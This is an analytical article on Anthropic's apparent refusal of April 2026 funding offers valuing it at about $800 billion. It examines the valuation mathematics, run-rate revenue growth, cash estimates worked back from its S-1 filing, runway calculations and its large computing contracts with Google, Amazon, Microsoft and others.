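# Why Anthropic turned down funding offers valuing it at up to $800 billion in April 2026

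## What investors offered in April 2026, and how Anthropic responded

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them to businesses, software developers and the general public. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

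In April 2026 Anthropic was still private, so it raised money by selling new shares directly to investment funds and other companies rather than on a stock exchange. That month news outlets reported that several investors had offered it money at a valuation of around $800 billion, more than twice its valuation in the round it had closed in February. Anthropic did not take the money. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). In November it held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The $800 billion valuation looks low in hindsight, but nobody could be sure of that in April, so the later prices don't by themselves explain the decision. No public explanation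 from the company has come to light.

### How a funding round sets a price

In a funding round, a private company creates new shares and sells them to investors. Much of the bargaining is over the pre-money valuation, the value put on the company before the new investment. Dividing that value by the number of existing shares gives the share price. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment, because the company owns that cash once the deal closes.

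For example, Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G round at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investment fund that led the round with the investment firm Coatue, published the same valuation. Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues' Bloomberg report on the April offers, *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*, gives the pre-money valuation as $350 billion, which is the post-money figure minus the $30 billion raised.

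Suppose Anthropic had 3.5 billion shares before the round (an invented number that makes the division easy). Each share would have been worth $100, and the $30 billion would have bought 300 million new shares. The new investors would then have owned 300 million of 3.8 billion shares, or 7.9% of the company.

If an investor offers $800 billion pre-money, each of those 3.8 billion shares is worth about $211, so someone who bought in February has slightly more than doubled their money on paper in two months. If the $800 billion is post-money, the gain is smaller because that figure includes the new investor's cash. If the new investment were $30 billion, the existing shares would be worth $770 billion, or about $203 each.

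Press accounts differed on which February valuation they compared the April offers with. Mascarenhas and colleagues used $350 billion, while Reuters' *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to US$800 billion valuation* (2026) gave the February valuation as $380 billion. $800 billion is more than double either figure. The American Bazaar (2026), which summarised the first report of the offers, mistakenly wrote that $800 billion would "nearly double" the current valuation, when it is 2.1 times $380 billion.

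Companies usually decide when to open a funding round, then prepare their figures, approach investors and let them compete. A preemptive offer is an investor's offer to fund a company before it has started raising money. The investor hopes to get in ahead of rivals, so it has to offer a price good enough to persuade the company to skip the competition. A company with many interested investors can let such an offer lapse without losing much, since it can probably get the same price or close to it by opening a round later. The risk is that market conditions worsen before then.

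According to The American Bazaar, the original report noted that sought-after startups often receive preemptive offers and turn them down, so Anthropic's refusal is somewhat less strange than the $800 billion figure makes it seem. The offers were unusual in the size of the valuation and how quickly it had risen since February.

### What the press reported on 14 and 15 April

Business Insider first reported the offers on Tuesday 14 April. According to Reuters' account of that report, venture capital firms (funds that buy stakes in young private companies) had made Anthropic multiple offers "in recent weeks", at valuations "as high as" $800 billion. Bloomberg followed within hours. *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), an early version on Bloomberg Law, is time-stamped 00:06 UTC on 15 April, still the evening of 14 April in the United States. Mascarenhas and colleagues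 wrote of "several offers" for a new funding round that could value the company at "about US$800 billion or higher".

These two descriptions of the price do not quite agree. Business Insider put $800 billion at the top of a range, so some of the offers may have been well below it. Bloomberg put it nearer the bottom, and Bloomberg Law's headline said "over" $800 billion. Perhaps the offers clustered around $800 billion and the newsrooms rounded in different directions, or perhaps the sources had seen different offers. There is no way to tell from the published accounts, so it seems safest to treat $800 billion as an approximate figure that could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

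Both stories relied on anonymous sources. Bloomberg cited "people familiar with the matter" who asked not to be named because the information was private. They could have been employees of a bidder, existing shareholders or people at Anthropic. Which they were matters a little, because their interests differ and an existing shareholder, for example, benefits from news of offers at an $800 billion valuation. Reuters could not immediately verify either report. The two stories may not be fully independent confirmation, since the same people may have talked to both newsrooms, and Bloomberg acknowledged that Business Insider had already published some of the details.

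A good deal is missing from the accounts:

- The bidders. No firm is named. The American Bazaar's summary does quote two admirers from an AI conference the week before: Jared Quincy Davis, who runs the cloud computing company Mithril, and Tomasz Tunguz of the venture firm Theory Ventures. They were praising Anthropic's growth and its new model, and nothing in the summary identifies either of them as a bidder.
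- The amounts. A valuation is a price per share in disguise, and it doesn't reveal how many shares anyone wanted. An offer of $1 billion at $800 billion and an offer of $50 billion at $800 billion would be very different propositions for a company with large bills.
- The terms. Investors in private companies often negotiate over more than price, for example over board seats, or over who gets paid first if the company is sold for less than hoped. Mascarenhas and colleagues wrote that it was not clear whether Anthropic would accept the investors' terms, without describing them.
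- Whether $800 billion was pre-money or post-money. Bloomberg compared it with a pre-money figure, which hints at the first reading but doesn't settle it.

It is also unclear how firm the offers were. Bloomberg's sources described the discussions as early and said a deal could fail or its details could change. An "offer" could be a signed proposal with money behind it, or only an informal message that an investor would buy in at an $800 billion valuation.

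### Whether Anthropic refused

Mascarenhas and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had "so far resisted" the overtures, and none of the reporting used a word as strong as "refused." One of their sources said the company had not ruled out raising new money in the coming months. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic and investors were in discussions.

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not immediately respond to Reuters. Apart from the chief executive, the person most likely to know why the company turned down the offers was Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. A profile in The Information, a technology news site, described him as a key force within the company who stayed "far out of the spotlight". His statements in the company's announcements that spring were about customer demand and computing capacity and did not mention the offers.

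Two weeks later, on 29 April, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to consider a round at a higher price, and that it "had previously resisted several inbound proposals". So it is fair to say that Anthropic turned down the offers of early and mid-April, in the sense that it didn't accept them and no deal at that price followed. There's no evidence that it formally rejected any of them or told investors it didn't want their money.

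Anthropic's refusal also lasted only about a month, if the first offers came "in recent weeks" before 14 April and the company was weighing new ones by the 29th. A reason to do with timing or price fits that better than a settled objection to outside capital or to selling more of the company, which would have had to disappear by May.

The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026), published on 15 April, suggested that Anthropic might expect a higher price later, and that it might want to keep control of who owned its shares ahead of an IPO. Both ideas are sensible, and later sections return to them, but they were the writer's own inferences, with no source inside the company behind them. The reporters' sources said nothing about the company's attitude except that it was resisting the offers and might still raise money.

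### Why investors bid so high

The main reason was the growth in Anthropic's sales, which the company reports as run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a description of Anthropic's formula that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had obtained from a person familiar with the matter. The company takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13 to cover 364 days, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income.

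A run rate of $30 billion means that Anthropic had sold between $2.3 billion (if every customer paid by usage) and $2.5 billion (if every customer subscribed) in its latest four weeks or month. The figure assumes that sales will stay at that level for the following eleven months, which is probably too cautious for a company growing this fast but could be too generous if customers cut back or switch to a rival.

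The run rate stood at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic gave it as $14 billion in the Series G announcement of 12 February. On 3 March Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that it had passed $19 billion, a story summarised in PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion*. Then on 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced that it had passed $30 billion. (Bloomberg's April report dated the $19 billion figure to "just a few months before". It was less than five weeks old when the company announced $30 billion, so that wording makes the growth look slower than it was.)

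The run rate more than tripled from the end of December to 6 April, an average doubling time of about eight weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reports finding no company, in any industry or era, that had grown its revenue this fast at this scale without acquisitions.

Anthropic was also gaining large customers. In February it counted more than 500 business customers each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, and by 6 April more than 1,000. Investors value such customers because they tend to build a supplier's product into their own operations, although the figures do not show how many would stay if a rival released a better or cheaper model.

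Willison (2026) noted that the technology writer Ed Zitron had been extremely sceptical of the $30 billion run-rate figure. Willison himself thought outsiders could trust Anthropic's numbers because they appeared in announcements of funding rounds, and lying to investors who have just handed over billions would be securities fraud. That argument works well for the $14 billion figure from February, but it's weaker for the $30 billion, which Anthropic published when no round was open, in the announcement of a deal for computing capacity with Google and the chip company Broadcom.

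Over the summer, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported, based on documents seen by Bloomberg, that actual revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion. That is slightly more than the roughly $4.4 billion a company would take in if its run rate grew at a steady percentage pace from $9 billion to $30 billion over the quarter. So the run rate investors relied on in April seems to have been a roughly accurate measure of sales at the time.

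PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) put the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, about half of its run rate at the end of that year. An investor who bought in at an $800 billion valuation would have paid about 174 times that revenue. That price makes sense only if the investor expects the growth to continue for a long time.

At $800 billion, Anthropic would have been priced slightly below OpenAI, its main rival and the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had reported in March that it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion after a $122 billion round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's shares were also already trading in secondary sales, in which existing holders sell their shares and the company receives no money. On Caplight, an exchange for such trades, the share price implied a valuation of $688 billion in mid-April,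 up 75% in three months, according to The American Bazaar. An $800 billion offer was only about 16% above that, though the comparison is rough at best because secondary trading in private companies is often thin and a few deals can move the price.

News about the company's products added to the interest. Anthropic had just unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company said a wide release would be irresponsible. A dispute with the US Defense Department over the safe use of Anthropic's tools had also made the company more prominent. It's hard to say how much these events contributed to the $800 billion valuation, if at all, and the revenue figures seem sufficient to explain the bids.

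### The offers as a multiple of revenue

One common way to compare prices for a fast-growing company is to divide its valuation by its run-rate revenue. The ratio was about 27 for both Series G ($380 billion divided by $14 billion) and the April offers ($800 billion divided by $30 billion).

| | Valuation | Latest announced run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, pre-money | $350 billion | $14 billion | 25.0 |
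| Series G, post-money | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| Caplight trading, mid-April | $688 billion | $30 billion | 22.9 |
| April offers | $800 billion | $30 billion | 26.7 |

Investors were offering more than double the February price because Anthropic's sales had doubled, so the price for each dollar of sales was almost the same. It rose about 7%, from 25.0 to 26.7 times sales, if the $800 billion was pre-money, or fell slightly, from 27.1 to 26.7, if it was post-money.

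The true multiple was probably lower than the table shows. Anthropic said on 6 April that its run rate had already passed $30 billion, and sales presumably kept growing. At the pace of the previous five weeks, the run rate would have reached about $33 billion by the day of the Business Insider story. An $800 billion valuation would then be 24 times revenue, a lower multiple than Series G investors had paid post-money. This is an extrapolation that nobody outside the company could have confirmed at the time, though Anthropic's managers could see the daily sales.

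Whether this was a good offer depends on how the multiple should have changed as Anthropic grew. One could argue that it should have fallen, because doubling sales from $30 billion is harder than doubling them from $14 billion, and investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger and its growth slows. On that view, keeping the multiple at 27 was generous. One could also argue that it should have risen, because growth had not slowed between February and April, and a company that had just shown it could double in eight weeks was a safer bet. If the run rate doubled again by early June, a buyer at $800 billion would have paid about 13 times revenue. Anyone at Anthropic who expected that would not have found the offer especially tempting.

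Adjusted for Anthropic's growth, the offers roughly matched the February price, and they came from investors the company had not approached. A fairly ordinary reason might be enough to explain why it turned them down, whereas refusing double its fair price would have required a strong reason unrelated to price. This comparison doesn't establish what Anthropic's reason was.

There are four explanations to test. Anthropic may not have needed the cash, having raised $30 billion only two months earlier. It may have wanted to avoid dilution, which shrinks existing owners' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. A private round in April might have disrupted its preparations to list on the stock market, which it had discussed doing as soon as October. Finally, it may have expected investors to pay more if it waited.

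## How much cash Anthropic had

The simplest explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic already had enough money. Most private companies in the United States do not have to publish their accounts, so outsiders could not check this until Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Working back from those filings gives a balance of roughly $60 billion in mid-April, when the company was close to covering its running costs.

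### The balance at the end of June

A company's balance sheet usually splits the money it can spend at short notice into cash, which is mostly bank deposits, and short-term investments, such as government bonds, which it can sell or expects to collect on within about a year. It makes sense to add the two.

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic held $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *AI新創Anthropic現金逾1300億美元 超越輝達蘋果總和* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary that credits CNBC. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

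In Fortune's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) gives a lower figure of $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after the $65 billion May round. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is the $131.7 billion with the decimal dropped. Different definitions don't seem to explain Tully's lower figure, since it covers the same two items. The $122 billion may be a slip for the $112 billion of cash alone, but that is a guess.

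Comparing each figure with the total Anthropic had raised from investors, which Mowshowitz puts at $141 billion, gives a rough test of which is right. If $131.7 billion was left at the end of June, Anthropic had spent about $9 billion more than it took in from customers over its whole life. It generated about $3.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, so its net spending up to the end of 2025 would have been about $13 billion. If $122 billion was left, that net spending would have been more than $22 billion.

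东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, puts accumulated losses at $156.2 billion on 30 September. Of that, $135.1 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, which used no cash. Other losses since the company was founded total about $21 billion, and some of those used no cash either. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have used up $22 billion by the previous December, so $131.7 billion is the better starting point.

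Anthropic's combined cash and short-term investments barely changed over the summer. Cash fell by $17 billion, but Anthropic had in effect moved that money into short-term investments. On 30 September it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, for a total of $131.9 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a larger figure, $146.6 billion of "liquidity", because it includes an unused credit line of nearly $15 billion, which Anthropic could draw on.

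### Working back to April

Press coverage of the filing focused on the cash balance at 30 June. An S-1 normally has a balance sheet for the last year-end and another for the latest quarter, so Anthropic may never have published a figure for 31 March 2026. That figure has to be estimated by taking the 30 June balance and subtracting the money that came in after 31 March.

| Step | From the S-1 balance | From Fortune's figure |
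|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June 2026 | $131.7 billion | $122 billion |
| Subtract Series H | −$65 billion | −$65 billion |
| Balance without Series H | $66.7 billion | $57 billion |
| Subtract cash generated from April to June (estimate) | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Estimated balance, 31 March 2026 | about $64 billion | about $54 billion |
| Subtract Series G | −$30 billion | −$30 billion |
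| Subtract cash generated from January to March (estimate) | −$0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Estimated balance, 31 December 2025 | about $33 billion | about $24 billion |

Two weeks of business would hardly have changed the March figure, so the best single estimate for mid-April is also about $64 billion, roughly half of it from Series G. This estimate could be wrong in several ways.

The largest uncertainty is when investors paid for Series H. Anthropic announced the round on 28 May, but *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a web page for prospective investors, quotes the company as saying that the $65 billion included $15 billion of "previously committed investments from hyperscalers" (the largest cloud computing companies), of which $5 billion came from Amazon. It dates Amazon's agreement to invest "$5 billion now" to 20 April, several days after the first reports of the $800 billion offers, so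 Anthropic probably did not yet have that money when it was resisting the offers.

It is less clear when Anthropic received the other $10 billion. If it arrived before mid-April or after June, the table subtracts $10 billion too much and the April balance was closer to $74 billion. The table also subtracts too much if investors paid any of the remaining $50 billion after June.

Anthropic's April balance would have been lower than the table suggests if the company borrowed money or sold more convertible notes outside Series H between mid-April and June, or if some Series G investors paid late. It would have been higher if Anthropic repaid debt that spring or moved money into longer-term investments.

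The $3 billion for April to June is also an estimate, because the reported cash flow covers the whole half-year. Most of that cash flow probably came in the second quarter, when the business was much more profitable, and an error of $1 billion or $2 billion in the split would make little difference.

The third quarter shows roughly how far off this kind of sum can be. 东方财富网's nine-month figure implies that operations brought in about $2.7 billion from July to September, yet cash and short-term investments rose by only $0.2 billion. The other $2.5 billion or so may have been spent on equipment. An error of that size in the April estimate wouldn't be surprising, but it would be small compared with a balance of $64 billion.

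Even by Fortune's lower figure, Anthropic had over $50 billion in cash. It would have needed an investor quickly in mid-April only if much of that money came from a large, unreported inflow between then and June.

### How fast Anthropic was using its cash

A $64 billion balance could be ample or barely enough, depending on how quickly a company spends it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly revenue and operating results from the amended S-1. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) adds the adjusted operating margins for the first two quarters.

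| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | +19% | +15% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$0.6 billion | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half despite a $974 million profit in the second quarter, which implies a first-quarter loss of $1.667 billion. The bottom row is revenue multiplied by the margin. Its first two entries add up to $1.6 billion, which matches the adjusted profit Anthropic reported for the first half.

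An operating margin is the profit from running the business divided by revenue. Anthropic's adjusted version leaves out pay in shares and donations that used no cash. Since neither takes money out of the bank, the adjusted figure is more useful for estimating how long the money would last. However, companies like adjusted figures because they look better, and pay in shares is a real cost to existing owners.

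Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. It had to pay for the computing capacity, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The donation charge did not reduce its cash balance, and without that charge Anthropic would have reported an operating profit for the quarter.

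The improvement from the first quarter to the second came mainly from sales growing faster than computing costs. Tully reports that in the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic collected less than 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it was collecting $2.08. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) puts computing spending for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Subtracting Tully's $5.6 billion for the second quarter leaves $3.35 billion for the first, which means Anthropic collected about $1.41 per dollar spent on computing that quarter. Anthropic also spent $3.15 billion on staff in the half-year and a similar amount on sales, marketing and partnerships, so covering its computing costs was not enough to make a profit.

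Operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, was only $482 million. That left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, so Anthropic was not using up its investors' money over the half-year as a whole.

Some of that inflow may have been temporary. Franzen reports that the company attributed the improvement partly to when customers paid it and when it paid vendors. If a customer pays in June for a service it will use in the autumn, or Anthropic pays a June invoice in July, Anthropic has more cash at the end of June but hasn't earned any more. Operating cash flow was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted operating profit, and timing could account for much of the difference.

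Anthropic's capital spending looks low because it mostly rents its computing capacity, so the cost appears in operating expenses as it uses the machines. According to Tully, it has in some cases begun buying the chips and paying to equip data centres that other companies operate, which requires much more cash upfront.

### The runway calculation

A company's runway is how long its cash would last if it raised no more, usually calculated by dividing the cash by the loss per quarter. Anthropic's adjusted loss in the first quarter was 13% of $4.73 billion, or about $615 million. At that rate, the $30 billion from Series G alone would have lasted a little over twelve years, and the full $64 billion about 26 years.

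Those numbers vary too much with the choice of loss to be taken literally, as the table shows for three measures that all seem reasonable.

| Loss used | Loss per quarter | How long $30 billion lasts | How long $64 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating loss, first quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | 49 quarters | 104 quarters |
| Operating loss, first quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | 18 quarters | 38 quarters |
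| Average operating loss, second half of 2025 | about $3 billion | 10 quarters | 21 quarters |

The last row is based on the 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), minus the $2.14 billion that Anthropic lost in the first half of 2025. It includes non-cash costs, so it overstates how fast Anthropic was using up its cash. At the free cash flow of early 2026, the cash would never run out.

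The results vary so much because the loss is a small difference between two large numbers. In the first quarter, Anthropic had $4.7 billion of revenue and about $5.3 billion of adjusted costs. If those costs had been 20% higher, with no extra sales, the loss would have nearly tripled, and $30 billion would have lasted 18 quarters instead of 49.

More seriously, the calculation assumes next year will look like last quarter, which Anthropic was not planning for. Its adjusted costs rose 75% from the first quarter to about $9.4 billion in the second. Revenue grew even faster, so the company moved into profit, but it could not be sure of that when it ordered the capacity.

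Extra cash extends a company's runway by less when losses are growing than when they are steady. In an invented example, much worse than what happened to Anthropic, a company loses $0.6 billion in its first quarter and the loss then doubles every quarter. It would lose $18.6 billion over five quarters and $37.8 billion over six, so $30 billion would run out in the sixth quarter and $64 billion in the seventh. Doubling the cash would double the runway if losses were steady, but here it adds only about one quarter. A company that fears losses growing this fast therefore has a reason to raise far more than it would need at its latest rate of loss.

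Anthropic also pays for computing capacity long after ordering it. 康 reports that the company usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense only when the capacity becomes available. Much of the computing in its accounts for early 2026 would therefore date from orders in the second half of 2024 or the first months of 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller. Orders placed in April 2026 would mostly reach the accounts in 2027.

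By November, Anthropic expected to pay about $70.7 billion under its computing contracts within twelve months, according to 金融界's *Anthropic手握超2300亿美元资金，CEO却还想借钱研发AI* (2026). That is more than its entire estimated balance in April. Some of those contracts were still unsigned in April, so its managers were not yet facing the full amount, but the figure shows how little a 49-quarter runway would have meant to them.

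### What managers could know in mid-April

Most of these figures became public in the autumn, and Anthropic's managers did not have all of them when the offers came in. They knew the company's bank balance, its daily sales and roughly how the first quarter had gone, even if the accounts for that quarter were not finished. They did not know that the second quarter would bring the company's first operating profit.

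Anthropic lost more than $8 billion in 2025 and was still losing money, though much less, in the first three months of 2026. Based on those results alone, a cautious finance chief might well have wanted more cash.

April's sales, however, gave managers good reason to think the quarter could be profitable. Run-rate revenue of $30 billion corresponds to about $7.5 billion a quarter. If sales had stayed at that rate and adjusted costs had stayed at their first-quarter level of $5.3 billion, Anthropic would have made an adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion, almost exactly what it did make.

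But costs rose from $5.3 billion to $9.4 billion, so sales of $7.5 billion would have left Anthropic with a loss of about $1.9 billion. The loss would have been somewhat smaller if sales had stalled, because part of the computing bill depends on how much customers use the models. The profit therefore depended on growth continuing through May and June. Fortune (2026) reports that run-rate revenue reached $47 billion by mid-May, so managers would have had much better evidence a month after the first offers than when they arrived.

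By early June, there were reports that Anthropic projected its first operating profit for the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), an article for a marketplace in private company shares. It is unknown when managers first made that projection. If they already had it in mid-April, they had less reason to worry about money than the first-quarter accounts suggest.

None of this changes Anthropic's cash position in April very much. Even if managers had budgeted for continued losses of $3 billion a quarter, as in late 2025, their $64 billion would have lasted about five years. Raising money that month would have seemed urgent only if they expected spending to rise very steeply or sales to collapse.

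### Why the cash explanation falls short

Anthropic was able to refuse because it had ample cash. A company that will run out of money in six months has to take any decent offer seriously, and investors who know this can press it on price and terms. Anthropic could instead let the April offers lapse, watch its sales for another month or two and decide later, with little risk of running out of money if markets worsened in the meantime.

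Having enough cash is a much weaker explanation for why Anthropic *wanted* to refuse, because six weeks later it accepted $65 billion, about as much money as it already had. By then, sales had risen by more than half from the level announced in early April, and the company was on its way to a profitable quarter. If having enough money was the reason to refuse in April, it was an even better reason in late May. Cloud companies had committed $15 billion of the total earlier, but this doesn't explain why Anthropic took the other $50 billion.

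A large balance does not seem to have kept Anthropic from raising money at any other point in 2026, including May. It probably had between $24 billion and $33 billion at the end of 2025, and it still raised $30 billion in February. It had $131.9 billion at the end of September and went ahead with an IPO. 金融界 reports that the IPO and a $26 billion private share sale alongside it were expected to bring cash and short-term investments to about $232.4 billion. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that he hoped Anthropic would earn a credit rating good enough to borrow by selling bonds as well.

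The cash explanation could still hold if managers thought they had enough in mid-April and then changed their minds. Their spending expectations would have to have changed, particularly for the computing contracts Anthropic was negotiating that spring, because the cash balance gave them no reason to reconsider.

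## Computing contracts, and the money taken from Amazon and Google

While Anthropic was resisting the April offers, it was signing computing contracts worth several times the roughly $64 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. That makes it less likely that it turned investors away because it had enough money. Within ten days of the first reports of the offers, it took $15 billion from Amazon and Google at less than half the price the other investors were offering.

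### What Anthropic had agreed to buy

A computing commitment is a contract to pay for data centre capacity or chips in future years. Suppliers often describe its size in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Some of these commitments were public by mid-April. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to 18 November, the same day that Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest in the company. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, starting in 2027, but did not give a price. PYMNTS's *Google Doubles Down on Anthropic With New $40 Billion Investment* reports that Anthropic called this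 deal an expansion of the $50 billion plan, so the two may overlap.

Anthropic also made an agreement in October 2025 for up to a million Google chips, which the press valued at "tens of billions" of dollars, and a deal of about $6.8 billion with the data centre company CoreWeave on 10 April. Both figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors that pieces together Anthropic's obligations from other companies' filings.

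Anthropic's managers knew about a much larger commitment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a contract with Google's cloud business in March and must now spend at least $121.3 billion under it. The minimum may have been lower in March, since the companies amended the contract through October.

| Signed or announced | Supplier | Amount | Period |
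|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | US data centre plan | $50 billion | not given |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion announced; at least $44.9 billion in the S-1 | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| March 2026 | Google's cloud | at least $121.3 billion, as amended | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | not announced | from 2027 |
| 10 April 2026 | CoreWeave | about $6.8 billion | several years |
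| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | over $100 billion announced; at least $110.0 billion in the S-1 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month, up to $45 billion | to May 2029 |
| July 2026 | TeraWulf | 20-year lease of 401 megawatts | delivery in late 2027 and early 2028 |

The first reports of the $800 billion offers appeared less than a week before the Amazon contract was announced, so the contract's main terms were probably close to final by then. Including that contract, Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies came to around $270 billion, about four times its cash.

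On 24 April Google's cloud business also agreed to supply five gigawatts over five years, according to Quartz (2026). This may be largely the same capacity as in the 6 April deal, because Anthropic (2026) listed only one five-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom when it announced its May funding round.

### How the contracts use cash

Anthropic pays for a $110 billion contract over several years, as the supplier makes capacity available. Sean spreads each contract's minimum evenly over its term and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. On that basis, the three contracts would have cost about $30 billion in the twelve months after mid-April, since Microsoft's starts only in November. The true figure was probably lower, because new data centres take time to open.

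Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If a contract's minimum were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $7 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $3 billion. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end any of the three cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any part of the Microsoft contract covering capacity that Microsoft never delivered.

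Kahn (2026) emphasises this risk in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and it would still have to pay its largest bills if they did.

The SpaceX deal is easier to leave. Anthropic later enlarged it to a maximum of $120.5 billion. Payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the maximum. But SpaceX can leave too, so Anthropic can't fully rely on the capacity.

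Anthropic also spreads the cost by leasing Google's chips from a separate company, which buys them with money from outside investors. Cape Fear Advisors puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would have to cover lenders' losses up to that amount. Forkast gives a total of $71 billion for such debt, but this seems to include a second deal of $36 billion that was still preliminary.

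Anthropic does not have to pay all of its chip rent in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement, effective 31 March 2026, under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (a form of IOU) in place of quarterly rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. This is expensive borrowing, but it saves cash while Anthropic is expanding.

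So the contracts did not create an emergency in April, because the bigger bills were due later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the five-year chip leases through Broadcom at about $161 billion, or $32 billion a year on average. With the three cloud contracts, the total comes to about $66 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's run-rate revenue in mid-April. It's unclear how many of those leases Anthropic had agreed to by then, but its managers could see that by 2027 they would need either much higher sales or much more capital. They could safely wait a few weeks or months to raise that capital.

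### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $518 billion to $895 billion. The lowest comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* puts the commitments in that draft at at least $518 billion over a decade, with six partners. After the public filing on 26 October, Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts, and Parekh estimated roughly $800 billion.

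Much of the gap between the last two may come from Anthropic's agreement to buy further TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. According to Zinner, the company leaves this agreement out of its table of contractual commitments because the cost depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions.

| Item in the October S-1 | Amount |
|---|---|
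| Chip leases through Broadcom | about $161 billion |
| SpaceX, maximum | $120.5 billion |
| Google's cloud, minimum | $114.5 billion |
| Amazon, minimum | $110.0 billion |
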